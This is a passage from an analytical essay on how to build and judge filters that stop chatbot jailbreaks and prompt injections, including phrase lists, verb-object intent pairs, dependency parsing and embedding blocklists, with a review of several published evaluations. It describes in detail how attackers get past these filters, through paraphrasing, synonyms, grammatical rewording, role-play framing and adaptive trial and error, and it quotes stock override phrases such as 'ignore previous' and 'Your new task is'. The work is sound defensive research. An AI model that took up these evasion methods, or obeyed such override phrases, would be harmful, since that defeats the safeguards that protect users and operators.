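That explanation is reasonable, but other weaknesses in the method might also have contributed. A word had to resemble a seed to get onto a list, so an attack with unfamiliar vocabulary would have supplied no entries even if it appeared in the dataset many times. Word vectors also tend to place opposites such as "ignore" and "follow" close together, because people use them in similar sentences. The team built the lists from the injected prompts alone and describes no comparison with the harmless prompts it also had, so nothing in the procedure removes words like "system" or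 "new" that are equally common in both.

The test results may also overstate how well the lists work. Kokkula and colleagues split their dataset into training and test parts, but they don't say whether the lists came only from the training part. If the lists were also built from the test prompts and still missed so many of them, they would do worse on new prompts.

Palisade flags a prompt if any of its three layers does. An injection must get past all three, which greatly reduced the misses, but a false alarm from any one layer is enough to flag a harmless prompt. The team accepts more false alarms than it would like because it considers a missed injection worse. That may be right for a system that can send money or delete files, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot that answers questions about recipes.

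### Patterns that a model writes

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, automated nearly the whole procedure. They tested how well an operator could block a new attack after seeing only a few examples of it. They generated the examples by running six attack strategies on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They used a different 100 requests to test further attacks of the same kind, and another 100 to test altered versions of the attacks.

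A handful of examples is very little to build a list from, so the team had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B write imitations of each one with other harmful goals, a step they call proliferation. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tried to write a regular expression for every example and imitation. A program checked each expression and sent it back with an explanation if it didn't work, ran too slowly, missed the prompt it was meant for or matched an ordinary prompt. Claude had up to five tries. The filter kept every expression that passed and blocked prompts that matched any of them.

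After a single example of each strategy, the regular expressions cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 15, averaged over three models already protected by a trained classifier, Llama Guard 2. The expressions still helped against altered versions of the attacks, but much less. A classifier that the team trained on the same examples and imitations lost far less of its effect on the altered versions.

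The alterations explain the difference. One strategy encodes requests as numbers or shifts their letters along the alphabet, and its altered version uses Morse code. A pattern that recognizes long runs of numbers won't match dots and dashes. The altered version of ReNeLLM asks the model to complete a paragraph instead of a table or a script. These are small changes to known attacks, and Peng and colleagues didn't hold back an entire strategy, so their results don't show how well the patterns would work against a new one.

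One of the six strategies was probably too easy for a list to block. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests. Llama Guard 2 stopped the plain version every time, so the team added a fixed sentence to each message to claim that the message was safe. This got the messages past the classifier, but a single pattern matching that sentence would stop the whole strategy, including the altered version, which differs only in having more examples.

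Increasing proliferation from no imitations to 1,000 attempts per strategy roughly halved the attack success rate against the regular expressions, averaged over the original and altered attacks. The rate against the trained classifier fell more, from 12% to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations hardly helped the regular expressions.

Some of the imitations weren't attacks. One, written in numeric code, decodes to a question about how to ensure secure access to a network. Another ends with a request for a household device that could warn a community in an emergency. Claude tried to write an expression for every imitation, including these. The check against ordinary prompts would reject an expression only if it matched one of those prompts.

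That check can miss expressions that block ordinary prompts. The team had 6,000 ordinary prompts in all, and an expression that matches none of them could still match as many as one in 2,000 later ones (the upper limit of a 95% interval). With several thousand examples and imitations, the filter could contain thousands of expressions, and their false matches could add up. Peng and colleagues found that the refusal rate on ordinary prompts rose, though by an amount they considered acceptable. A list that long also loses one of the method's main advantages, which is that a reviewer can read the whole list in an afternoon.

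The approach needs a supply of new attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that an operator can recognize a harmful answer after the model has given it, using checks too slow or expensive to run beforehand. The first people to use an attack therefore succeed. The team considers this tolerable when each failure does little harm, but not when a single answer could do great harm. They also warn that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design attacks to evade it, which they didn't test.

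### What a list inherits from its data

A list can only reflect the prompts that went into it, however carefully the operator counts. Language is the clearest example. Kokkula and colleagues removed every prompt that wasn't in English, partly because spaCy, the program they used to analyse the text, has more resources for English. That was practical for a small project, but it left the list with no German entries to match an injection written in German. Translating the entries helps only in part, since attackers in another language may favour phrases that don't correspond to the English ones.

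Topics also repeat. Among the few AdvBench requests that Peng and colleagues print, two ask, in slightly different words, how to make a bomb from household items. Such repetition inflates the counts for a few subjects. Requests that only one operator wants to block, such as homework questions sent to a taxi company's chatbot, won't appear in any public collection, so the operator has to write those entries by hand.

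Collections of jailbreak prompts also become outdated. JailbreakDB still includes 21 prompts from an old implementation of an attack that its developers later corrected. Many recorded attacks no longer work on newer models. When Hong and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without any filter, the average success rate was 4.7%, and most attacks that transform a prompt in a fixed way had rates close to zero. GPTFUZZER was the exception, at 41.8%. It has another model rewrite its prompts until one succeeds or it runs out of attempts. A list drawn from old prompts would mostly block what GPT-5.2 already refuses. JailbreakDB contains 11,808 prompts from GPTFUZZER, but a new run can produce different ones.

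Jailbreak collections include only attacks that someone recorded. Forum collections contain what people chose to share, and research collections contain what researchers thought of and published. Someone who finds a reliable jailbreak and wants to keep using it has good reason not to share it. An operator's own logs fill part of this gap, but only for attacks the operator noticed.

The ordinary prompts also have gaps, which are easier to overlook. Some of those in JailbreakDB come from synthetic data made for training models, so they don't show how people talk to a chatbot. Peng and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, but in a version where automatic filters had removed inappropriate content. This filtering is sensible if the aim is to collect clearly harmless prompts, but it may also remove honest questions about burglary, drugs or hacking, which a list is most likely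 to block by mistake.

This cleaning can change which entries go on the list. In the invented example, (bypass, security) appeared in 2 of 10,000 ordinary prompts and had a log-odds ratio of 5.1. If cleaning had removed 38 honest questions containing the pair, the true count would be 40 and the ratio about 2.3, which is below the threshold. The operator would then have blocked the shopkeeper's question because the cleaning had removed similar questions from the data.

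## Matching an intent through grammar

Once (bypass, security) is on an intent list, the filter has to find that pair in the user's prompt. The easiest approach is to count suspicious words and ignore the grammar. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried this in one stage of a larger defence, described in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*. Their program raises a flag for each suspicious keyword or pattern, such as "ignore", "secret" or repeated words, and blocks the prompt if there are enough flags. With a threshold of two, it would block "Can I ignore the secret ingredient in my gran's recipe?" They dropped this stage because it blocked harmless prompts that contained common keywords and missed newer, reworded attacks.

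Counting words can't show how they are related. A dependency parse of the recipe question links "ingredient" to "ignore" as its direct object, while "secret" modifies "ingredient". An intent filter would look up the pair (ignore, ingredient), find no match and allow the question.

No published paper appears to give a full list of disallowed intents for chatbot prompts along with test results. Anyone building a grammatical filter for prompts therefore has to combine parts that researchers have documented separately, including the pair lookup from Harris's email system, the lemmatizing step from jailbreak classifiers and the parser rules from a command detector.

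### The procedure

The assembled filter works like this:

1. Split the request into sentences.
2. Parse each sentence, so that every word has a part of speech and a labelled link to the word it depends on.
3. Find the verb that names the action the user is asking about. The simplest version skips this judgement and considers every verb.
4. Take the verb's direct object.
5. Reduce both words to their lemmas.
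6. Replace synonyms with the word on the intent list, so that "circumvent" becomes "bypass" and "protection" becomes "security".
7. Look up the resulting pair.
8. Block the request if the pair is on the list. If the parse produced no pairs at all, escalate the request to a slower check. Otherwise let it pass.

In pseudocode, the version that considers every verb is short:

```
check(request):
    found = empty set
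    for each sentence in split(request):
        tree = parse(sentence)
        for each verb in tree:
            for each direct object of verb:
                add (entry(lemma(verb)), entry(lemma(object))) to found
    if found and intent_list share a pair: return BLOCK
    if found is empty and request is not small talk: return ESCALATE
    return PASS
```

The function `entry` carries out step 6. Small talk is exempt because "Hello" and "Thanks" contain no verb–object pairs and don't need a slow check.

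Let P(x) be the set of pairs that the filter extracts from a request x, and L the intent list. The filter blocks x if

P(x) ∩ L ≠ ∅

so a single listed pair is enough, however many harmless ones surround it.

An escalated request could go to a person or to a language model. In *SelfDefend* (2024), a model summarizes the request's true intent in one sentence and identifies the part that breaks the rules. The sample answer in the model's instructions, "access private data without consent", is again a verb with its object.

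Replacing synonyms in the request keeps the list short, but it can cause the same false positives as adding them to the list. The filter can still block a question about disabling a smoke alarm, and the reviewer will no longer see (disable, alarm) among the entries.

### One request, link by link

For "Tell me how to bypass the security on this router", a parser should produce these links. Parsers abbreviate them differently, so the table uses ordinary grammatical terms.

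| Word | Depends on | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | no other word | root |
| me | Tell | indirect object |
| how | bypass | adverb |
| to | bypass | infinitive marker |
| bypass | Tell | complement |
| the | security | determiner |
| security | bypass | direct object |
| on | security | preposition |
| this | router | determiner |
| router | on | object of the preposition |

"Security" is the direct object of "bypass". Both words are already lemmas and neither needs replacing with a synonym, so the filter looks up (bypass, security) and blocks the request.

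The root of this sentence is "tell", not "bypass". A filter that checked only the root would detect a request for information, which nearly every chatbot user makes. The filter also has to follow the link from "tell" to its complement, and do the same for "show me", "explain" and "I'd like to know".

Considering every verb avoids this problem, but it also picks up verbs that describe the background to a request. "My neighbour bypassed the security on my router. How do I change the password?" gives the pairs (bypass, security) and (change, password). The filter blocks the message because of the first pair, although only the second is a request. Following the links from the request verb would correctly let the question through, if the operator has anticipated all the ways people make requests.

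An intent filter should also parse the original text before lemmatizing it. Before classifying a prompt, Rao, Singh and colleagues convert it to lower case, strip the punctuation, remove very common words and then reduce the rest to lemmas, using each word's part of speech to choose the right one. That works for a classifier that weighs individual words and short phrases. But it would reduce the router request to roughly "tell bypass security router", and a parser would struggle to find a sentence in that.

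### Six variations

The plain rule takes every verb and its direct object. Changing the grammar can hide the pair or make it appear in a harmless request. The table shows the rule's results for six variations.

| Request | Relevant pair extracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How can the security on this router be bypassed? | none | missed |
| Describe a bypass of the security on this router. | (describe, bypass) | missed |
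| How do I get around the login check on this router? | none, or (get, check) | missed |
| How do I find and bypass the security on this router? | (find, security) or (bypass, security) | depends on the parser |
| This router has security. How do I bypass it? | (bypass, it) | missed |
| How do I stop people bypassing our security? | (bypass, security) | wrongly blocked |

In the passive question, "security" is the grammatical subject. The widely used parser spaCy labels such subjects `nsubjpass`, so a simple repair is to treat the subject of a passive verb as its object. The new rule will also match "Our security was bypassed last night. Who should I call?" The plain rule already blocks the active version, "Someone bypassed our security", but people who don't know who broke in are likely to use the passive. Many of the added matches may therefore come from victims, as well as from students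 asking how thieves got into a museum.

Actions are harder to match when they are expressed as nouns, because a noun has no direct object. To catch "a bypass of the security", the operator can list nouns that name actions, such as "bypass", "removal" and "theft", and pair each with the noun that follows "of". But "of" sometimes introduces the person who acted. "The betrayal of the guards" could mean that the guards betrayed someone or that someone betrayed the guards, and the parse is the same for both. "A security bypass" needs another rule because "security" comes first and there is no "of". That rule would also block a building manager who asks for a template for the security bypass log that fire wardens sign.

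A filter that matches verb-object pairs can misread both the verb and the object in "get around the login check". A parser will usually treat "around" as a preposition and "check" as its object, which leaves "get" with no direct object. If it instead treats "around" as part of the verb, the pair is (get, check), which looks like a question about being paid. The filter can fix the verb by joining it to the small word after it, giving "get around", and mapping the result to "bypass". It also has to keep "login" with the head noun "check" to recognize the object as a kind of security.

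The operator then has to choose which combinations to include. "Get around", "get past" and "get through" can all mean "bypass", but adding "get through" will block "How early should I arrive to get through security at Heathrow?" "Get around security" is less common in questions about airports, so adding it blocks fewer harmless prompts. The grammar doesn't show which combinations are safe to add, so the operator has to compare each one with ordinary prompts, as with any other entry.

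Two joined verbs can share one object. In "find and bypass the security", "security" is the object of both verbs, but a parser links it to only one of them. If it links it to "find", the filter misses the request. The filter can avoid this by copying the object to any joined verb that lacks its own. This sometimes produces a false pair, such as (drink, tablet) from "Is it safe to drink and take these tablets?" Most false pairs are nonsense that no list contains, so they rarely cause the filter to block a harmless request.

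When a request uses a pronoun, the filter may extract only (bypass, it), and blocking that pair would also block requests about getting around a survey or a traffic jam. A program can work out what each pronoun refers to, but it can make mistakes, and it needs the earlier messages in the conversation because the user may have mentioned the router's security several turns ago. A cruder filter could count (bypass, it) as a match whenever "security" appears earlier. That would block "The security update keeps showing me a survey. How do I bypass it?", where "it" is almost certainly the survey.

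In "How do I stop people bypassing our security?", the parser correctly pairs "bypassing" with "security", but the filter wrongly blocks the question, because the user wants to prevent the bypassing. The operator could exempt any pair that depends grammatically on a verb such as "stop", "prevent" or "detect". However, a useful answer may well describe how people bypass security, so anyone who wants that description could ask for it as a defender would. Escalating these requests to a slower check would be better than letting them all pass, if the operator can accept the delay.

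Another fix uses the subject of the verb. In this question, "people" do the bypassing and the user does the stopping. A filter could block a pair only if the verb's subject is "I" or "we", or the verb has no subject, as in "Tell me how to bypass the security". That rule would let through the shopkeeper's question about how burglars bypass security in shops like his. It would also let through the same question from a burglar, and any story in which a character does what the user wants to learn.

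The first five repairs add pairs to P(x), provided the filter keeps the original pairs. Each can therefore raise the block rate but can't lower the false positive rate. The two repairs for the last question remove matches, so they have the opposite effect. Someone who adds all of the repairs at once and sees only the final error rates won't know which rule caused the errors. The rules also have to work together. "How can the login check be got around?" is passive and uses a phrasal verb, so the filter misses it unless the rule for passives recognizes "get around" as a single verb.

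### Commands and disallowed commands

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tests a parser on the related but easier task of detecting prompt injections by looking for commands. The data come from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people wrote opinions on policy questions, and a language model combined each group's opinions into a consensus statement. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in a group with an injection meant to change the statement, using 40 templates in five styles that ranged from direct orders to invented statistics.

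The detector uses spaCy and seven rules to find commands. The main rule matches sentences whose root is a verb with no subject, such as "Leave the UK". Four others match verbs joined to such a verb, sentences beginning with "let's", verbs after "please", and negative commands beginning with "do not". The sixth matches commands that have a subject but no modal verb such as "should", for example "You stop that". The last uses verb forms to match less typical commands, such as "Help needed urgently". The detector marks a text as an injection if it finds more than one command.

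People do express political opinions as commands, contrary to the reasoning that a person giving an opinion has little need to issue orders. The thesis illustrates the rule for joined verbs with a sentence about stopping illegal immigration and starting to protect citizens. This is a slogan addressed to a government, but its two commands are enough for the detector to classify it as an attack on the language model, because the parser can't identify whom a command is addressed to.

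An earlier test of the same seven rules, on opinions from the same experiment, shows how badly this can turn out:

| Text | Share that the detector flagged |
|---|---|
| Injections with emotional appeals | 53.5% |
| Injections with direct orders | 10.8% |
| Injections with false statistics | 8.7% |
| Injections claiming that agreement is impossible | 7.7% |
| Injections citing false authorities | 1.5% |
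| Genuine opinions | 43.7% |

The detector flagged honest participants about four times as often as it flagged direct orders. With the five styles weighted equally, it caught about 16% of the injections, so reversing its verdicts would have improved its results.

The threshold explains some of the misses. One template opens with an order to override the model's programming, then describes a new task in a sentence that begins "Your new task is". Grammatically, that is one command followed by a statement, so it falls below the threshold. Another template also contains only one command, which is to always argue that no consensus is possible. Lowering the threshold to one would catch more of these, but it would also flag everyone who wrote one imperative sentence. Injections that cite false authorities often contain no commands, only claims that economists or Nobel laureates support a policy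 and that the consensus statement should reflect this.

The last two rules seem the most likely cause of the false alarms. "You pay more and get less" is a complaint, but it has a subject and no modal verb, just like the command "You stop that". The seventh rule also accepts the verb form in "she pays", which English doesn't use for commands. The rule for verbs without a subject could also contribute, since people often leave out "I" in informal writing, as in "Think it should stay".

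Gudiño-Rosero also tested GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a language model that classifies text against a written policy. It flagged 99.31% of the injections and none of the genuine opinions. The policy forbids new instructions that promote a viewpoint, change the topic or erase other people's opinions, but it explicitly allows imperative or emotional language that doesn't ask the model to change the consensus. The language model therefore had to classify commands by their purpose, whereas the parser rules only checked for a command.

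Its result is impressive, but the injections came from those 40 templates, and the policy describes what they are meant to do. Nobody rewrote the injections after seeing which ones the model caught, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers will study any published detector and write text to evade it. Still, the gap between the two methods is far too large for the choice of templates to explain. False alarms also do serious harm here, because the defence replaces a flagged opinion with a note that it has been deleted. At the rate in the earlier test, the parser rules would remove more than two in five honest opinions from the debate.

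Commands are even less informative in a chatbot, because people use chatbots by giving them commands. "Tell me how to bypass the security on this router" and "Tell me how to bake bread" have almost the same structure, so a detector of imperatives treats them alike. It would also miss "How do I bypass the security on this router?", which isn't a command. Finding commands can help with step 3 of the procedure, because it shows which verbs might express the user's request. But the filter still needs the intent list to distinguish a request to bypass security from a request to bake bread.

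### When the parse is wrong

All of these rules depend on the parser analysing the sentence correctly. Suppose that the filter extracts the right pair from 80% of disallowed requests, and that 70% of those pairs are on the list. Ignoring lucky matches on some other pair, the block rate is

0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, or 56%.

Even if the operator adds every correctly extracted pair to the list, the block rate will never exceed 80%. Measuring the two figures separately is therefore worthwhile. The operator can mark the verb and object by hand in a few hundred real prompts, run the parser on them and count how often it finds the same pair. Accuracy figures from edited text such as news articles may be a poor guide, because people write prompts differently.

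Many prompts are fragments, like search engine queries. "Bypass router security" could be a command, but it also has the form of a compound noun, like "company car insurance". If the parser treats it as a noun, the filter finds no verb and extracts nothing. The filter also extracts nothing from "router security bypass", which is a noun phrase, though a human reader would understand the request just as easily.

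Typing mistakes can cause a wrong parse, or leave the parse correct but make the lookup fail. In "How do I bypas the security?", the misspelled word is easy to recognize as a verb from its position, so the parser may link it correctly to "security". The filter then looks up (bypas, security) and finds no match. "How do I by pass the security?" is worse, because "pass" is a real verb and the pair becomes (pass, security). That pair also fits harmless questions about going through airport security, so the operator can't simply add it to the list. Missing punctuation causes errors before parsing, since a message with no full stops may reach the parser as one long sentence.

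Code isn't written in sentences. A parser usually treats a function name like `bypass_security` as one unknown word, although any programmer can read it. The full stops in code can also confuse the sentence splitter, and a comment in ordinary English may end up attached to the symbols around it. Splitting names at underscores would expose the words "bypass" and "security", but a function with that name may only skip a login screen during testing. A filter could remove code before parsing and check only the surrounding text, which would work well unless the request was in a code comment.

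Long role-play prompts are difficult even when the parser makes no mistakes, because a single prompt might contain 60 verb–object pairs. Suppose that each pair in a harmless text has a one in a thousand chance of being on the list by accident. A short question with two pairs then has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, but a text with 60 pairs has a chance of

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058, or about 6%.

Longer texts will match more often, even though the pairs in a real text aren't independent. So a novelist who pastes in a chapter for editing is much more likely to trigger the filter than someone asking a brief question.

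Checking only the requested action would help the novelist, but it would also help someone writing a role-play jailbreak. If the final instruction is to continue the story, the requested pair is (continue, story), and the disallowed goal is in the narration. A story can also mention the security in one sentence and getting past it in another, so no verb has "security" as its object. The operator must choose between checking every verb, which blocks more fiction, and checking only requests, which misses any goal placed in the plot.

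The parser also makes the filter less predictable. Many modern parsers, including the one in Gudiño-Rosero's detector, are neural networks, so a reviewer can't tell from the intent list which pair the parser will extract from an unusual sentence. Updating the parser may change which requests the filter blocks, even if nobody has edited the list. The operator should therefore keep a set of test requests, including all the variations above, and run them after every update.

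When the parser finds no verb, the filter can instead look for both lemmas anywhere in the text. That would catch "bypass router security" and "router security bypass", but it would also block someone who types "social security after heart bypass" to ask about benefits after an operation.

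## What rewording does to a list

Even a perfect parser could match only the words on the list, and English has many words for most things people want to do. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a list can leave out.

### Counting the wordings

Suppose people can express the intent behind (bypass, security) with any of 12 verbs, such as "bypass", "circumvent" and "defeat", and any of 10 objects, such as "security", "protection" and "login check". Suppose they also have a choice of 4 constructions: active ("bypass the security"), passive ("the security can be bypassed"), relative clause ("security that someone can bypass") and noun phrase ("a bypass of the security"). If every combination makes sense, the intent has

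12 × 10 × 4 = 480 forms.

An operator who writes a phrase list with 5 of the verbs, 4 of the objects and only the active construction covers 20 forms, or about 4%. A parser with the right rules reduces the active, passive and relative-clause versions to the same pair, so the same vocabulary now covers 60 forms, or 12.5%. In general, the share covered is

(v / V) × (o / O) × (c / C)

where v, o and c are the numbers of verbs, objects and constructions that the filter handles, and V, O and C are the numbers that people can use.

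| Filter | Verbs | Objects | Constructions | Forms covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 4% |
| Pair list | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 12.5% |
| Pair list with a perfect parser | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 17% |
| Pair list with more synonyms | 9 | 7 | 3 | 189 | 39% |
| Pair list with every synonym | 12 | 10 | 3 | 360 | 75% |

Parsing lets a list match a verb and its object across different sentence structures, but the list still misses synonyms. With 5 verbs and 4 objects, it covers only a sixth of the forms, even with a perfect parser. Adding synonyms helps more, but coverage grows slowly because both words must be on the list. A list with half the verbs and half the objects has only a quarter of the pairs. Going from 20 pairs to 63 raises coverage to 39%, and someone has to check all 43 new pairs against ordinary prompts.

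These figures treat all 480 forms as equally likely, which makes the list look worse than it would in ordinary use. Most people choose common words. If the 5 listed verbs account for 80% of what people actually write, the 4 objects for 75% and the 3 constructions for 90%, and the three choices are independent, the pair list catches

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54, or 54%

of requests that nobody has tried to disguise. An operator who builds a list from collected attacks and tests it on similar attacks will see a figure like this one.

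An adaptive attacker can ignore the popular forms. The pair list leaves 420 others unblocked, and the attacker needs only one that the model will answer. Even if a list covers 90% of the forms, someone who tries them at random, moving on after each refusal, will get past the filter in about ten attempts on average. The same list can therefore stop a respectable share of people who type the first wording they think of, but almost nobody who keeps trying.

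### Eight patterns and 300 paraphrases

The size of the gap depends on the list and on who does the rewording. Maiorano (2026) measured it for a short list of regular expressions in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*. To find out which common safeguard stops which kind of attack, Maiorano built several small dummy applications. One had no safeguards, one had only a keyword filter, one had only usage limits (such as five requests per second), and one combined these safeguards with a few more.

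The keyword filter used eight regular expressions to match well-known jailbreak material such as DAN, "developer mode", "ignore previous", requests to repeat the text above and an emotional appeal involving a grandmother. A scanner first sent each application a fixed set of 17 attacks, including 6 jailbreaks and 2 attempts to make the application reveal its instructions. It recorded a finding whenever a reply showed that an attack had worked, and one attack could produce several findings. The unprotected application produced 12 findings for jailbreaks and 3 for leaked instructions. The filter removed all 15, and the result was the same in each of ten runs.

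This apparently perfect score came from a test that had much in common with the list. The filter already had patterns for the kinds of jailbreak used in at least five of the six cases. A developer who ran no other test would learn only that the patterns match the phrases they were written to match.

Maiorano then assembled a broader set of 60 attack templates, meant to be representative of public benchmarks, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each. The brackets give 95% intervals:

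| Attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20, 20% (8–42%) | 5 of 100, 5% (2–11%) |
| Requests for the instructions | 2 of 8, 25% (7–59%) | 0 of 40, 0% (0–9%) |
| Attacks of other kinds | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |
| All | 6 of 60, 10% (5–20%) | 5 of 300, 2% (1–4%) |

The filter wasn't designed for the attacks in the third row, so the totals make it look weaker than it is. On the two kinds of attack it was meant to stop, it blocked 6 of 28 originals, or 21%. It had blocked all of the fixed attacks, so the larger drop came from moving to a wider sample, before any paraphrasing.

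The fall from 20% to 5% also understates the effect of rewording, because most of the paraphrases came from templates that the filter had already missed. The filter blocked only six templates in their original form, and those six produced 30 paraphrases. It blocked just 5 paraphrases in total, so at least 25 of those 30 (83%) must have passed.

### How far to trust the drop

The sample is small, so the true block rate for original requests to reveal the instructions could be anywhere from 7% to 59%. Maiorano reports that the drops are statistically significant (p = 0.04 for jailbreaks and 0.02 for leaked instructions), but this calculation treats the paraphrases as independent. Five rewordings of one template by the same model are likely to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest.

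The instructions to Gemini matter more. Maiorano told it to reword each attack, keeping the intent but avoiding the original's trigger words, such as "DAN". A filter that looks for "DAN" will miss a prompt from which a model has deliberately removed it, so part of the drop was built into the test. The rewording is close to what an adaptive attacker would do if they knew or guessed which words the filter looks for. People who reword a request without thinking about the filter would presumably keep more of the listed words, so the drop for them would be smaller.

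Maiorano describes the drop as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, since other models or automated search might find better paraphrases. That is reasonable if the paraphrases still work as attacks, but the experiment can't show that they do. It tests only the filter, because the dummy applications mostly repeat the prompt back and can't refuse a bad request or fail to understand a clumsy one.

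A fifth application was meant to fill this gap by putting Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of safeguards. Its block rates were identical to those of the filter alone, and Maiorano concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these attacks. The test doesn't support even this cautious conclusion, because it detected refusals with a one-entry keyword list. Apart from error codes, it counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained "cannot help with that", the filter's standard wording. If Gemini refused in any other words, the test recorded the attack as unblocked. An earlier version of the test looked for "I'm sorry", which also appeared in a dummy application's ordinary replies, so those could be counted as refusals.

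Some of the paraphrases may not have asked for the same thing as the original attacks. Maiorano checked 15 of the 300 by hand. Even if all 15 kept the original intent, as many as 18% of the full set could have drifted from it (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Drift on that scale wouldn't account for at least 25 escapes out of 30. Maiorano argues that drift could exaggerate the drop in the block rate but not create it. In principle it could create it, since replacing every attack with harmless text would bring the block rate to zero.

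The paper contrasts the filter with limits on use, which showed no drop under paraphrasing. That comparison is uninformative because the limits blocked none of the original templates either. In an early run, they had appeared to block at least 98% of requests, but only because the test was sending more than five per second and the rate limit rejected them regardless of content. When Maiorano slowed the test down, the block rate of the application with every safeguard fell to the same 10% and 2% as the keyword filter. Anyone who tests a list inside a working product should check whether an unrelated limit is blocking requests, because this can make the list look excellent.

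The experiment gives good evidence that a short list of stock phrases fails when someone deliberately avoids those phrases, but only weak evidence of how large the drop would be elsewhere. It also didn't test a list of verb–object pairs. Such a list might still catch a request whose grammar had changed, but not one reworded with new synonyms, which Gemini was told to use.

### Blocking by distance in meaning

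Some defenders respond to rewording by keeping the list but comparing meanings instead of words. A program converts each sentence into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The filter then blocks a request if its embedding is within a distance the operator chooses from that of any sentence on the list.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a method for making that decision, called a Conformal Blocklist. The organizers built it for a public prompt-injection contest, in which contestants emailed a simulated assistant that could read a user's mail and send messages, trying to make it do something the user hadn't asked for. The blocklist holds sentences from successful attacks, each with its own distance threshold. Individual thresholds make sense because there may be only a few natural ways to reword a short order, while the wording of a long explanation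 can change much more without changing its meaning.

The name comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. In its standard form, it would work like this for one listed sentence s:

1. Have a language model write n paraphrases of s.
2. Measure the distance of each paraphrase from s, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose α, the share of paraphrases that the filter may miss.
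4. Set the threshold t to the k-th smallest distance, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Block any sentence whose distance from s is t or less.

With 99 paraphrases and an α of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest distance. Now suppose that the same model writes one more paraphrase. Before anyone measures it, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new order. The chance that it lands in one of the first 95, and so within the threshold, is 95%. In general,

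P(distance of a new paraphrase from s ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument holds regardless of how the embeddings work or how the distances are distributed. If the embeddings are poor, the paraphrases will be scattered and the threshold will be larger.

The 95% guarantee holds only if the new paraphrase comes from the same source as the other 99. Otherwise, it isn't equally likely to take each place in the order. A different model might reword more freely, and a person might make changes that no model would. *LLMail-Inject* therefore limits its guarantee to the paraphraser used to set the thresholds and offers none against adaptive attackers. Such an attacker can succeed even with the same paraphraser. If the filter misses 5% of one model's paraphrases, an attacker who generates 50 with that model and tries them all has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one past the filter.

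The guarantee also doesn't limit the false positive rate, because the calculation uses no legitimate email. A sentence with widely scattered paraphrases will have a large threshold, and a good deal of legitimate text may fall within it. It is also unclear how strict the contest's thresholds were, because the appendix gives α = 1, which doesn't fit its own definitions.

Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that the contest's first round, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew 370,724 submissions from 224 teams, who knew exactly which defences they faced. The top contestant had found it more effective to build prompts up gradually, testing along the way, than to start with large, complex ones. A blocklist's guarantee fails against this method because the attacker chooses each new wording based on what happened to the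 last. For the second round, which began in March 2025, the organizers added what Microsoft calls a "high-precision blocklist", designed to stop the first round's successful attacks and paraphrases of them.

In the second round, the organizers also strengthened almost every other defense. They cleaned the incoming text, upgraded two trained detectors, rewrote the instructions for a model that judged the emails, and changed the assistant's own prompt to discourage it from following instructions in emails. *LLMail-Inject* acknowledges that the blocklist's separate effect on that round can't be determined. To measure it, the organizers would have had to run the same attacks with and without the blocklist. The Conformal Blocklist's mathematical guarantee is sound, but attackers can avoid the conditions it covers, and there is no measured block rate for the conditions the blocklist was built for.

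### A store of known jailbreaks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related defence and reports figures for it. The defence first compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and scores it by its similarity to the three closest. If the prompt passes, a language model compares it with summaries of known attack strategies, and a final check examines the answer.

The team tested the defence on 1,440 jailbreak prompts after repeatedly replacing words in them with synonyms. Of these, 232 (16.1%) got past the store and 20 (1.4%) got past the whole system. The store alone therefore stopped about 84% of the reworded prompts, whereas Maiorano's patterns stopped at most 5 of 30.

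The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Chang and colleagues were testing their own system, and replacing words one at a time favors it because the store matches prompts by meaning, and a long role-play prompt keeps its structure and most of its meaning when its words change. The team's main results show that freer rewriting is harder to catch. The whole system caught every prompt based on two fixed role-play templates. It caught 70% to 77% of prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising the prompt, depending on the model under attack. It caught 78% to 91% of prompts from TAP, which searches through many model-written variants.

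The system also adds a jailbreak prompt to the store when the prompt gets past the input checks but the final check catches the answer. With a store that started empty, this raised detection from 3% to 80% after an average of 90 attack prompts. Peng and colleagues' fast-written patterns for new attacks depend on a similar loop, and both have the same gap, because a jailbreak leads to no update if the final check misses the answer.

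Matching by meaning loses some of the transparency that made lists attractive. An operator can still read the stored sentences and delete one that causes problems, but can't tell from them which other requests the filter will block, because that depends on an embedding that nobody can check by eye.

### When the intent is in the context

The rewordings so far all state the goal somewhere in a single message. Some requests don't state it in any one message, and a list can't catch these however many synonyms it contains.

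One kind of rewording leaves the intent to be inferred from the circumstances. *LLMail-Inject* includes attacks that read like ordinary work email. The contestants wanted the assistant to send a message that its user hadn't requested, and sending messages is the assistant's job. A parser would reduce such a request to something like (send, confirmation), which would be proper if it came from the user. The request is improper only because a stranger wrote it, and the filter can't detect that from a verb–object pair, which doesn't record who wrote the request.

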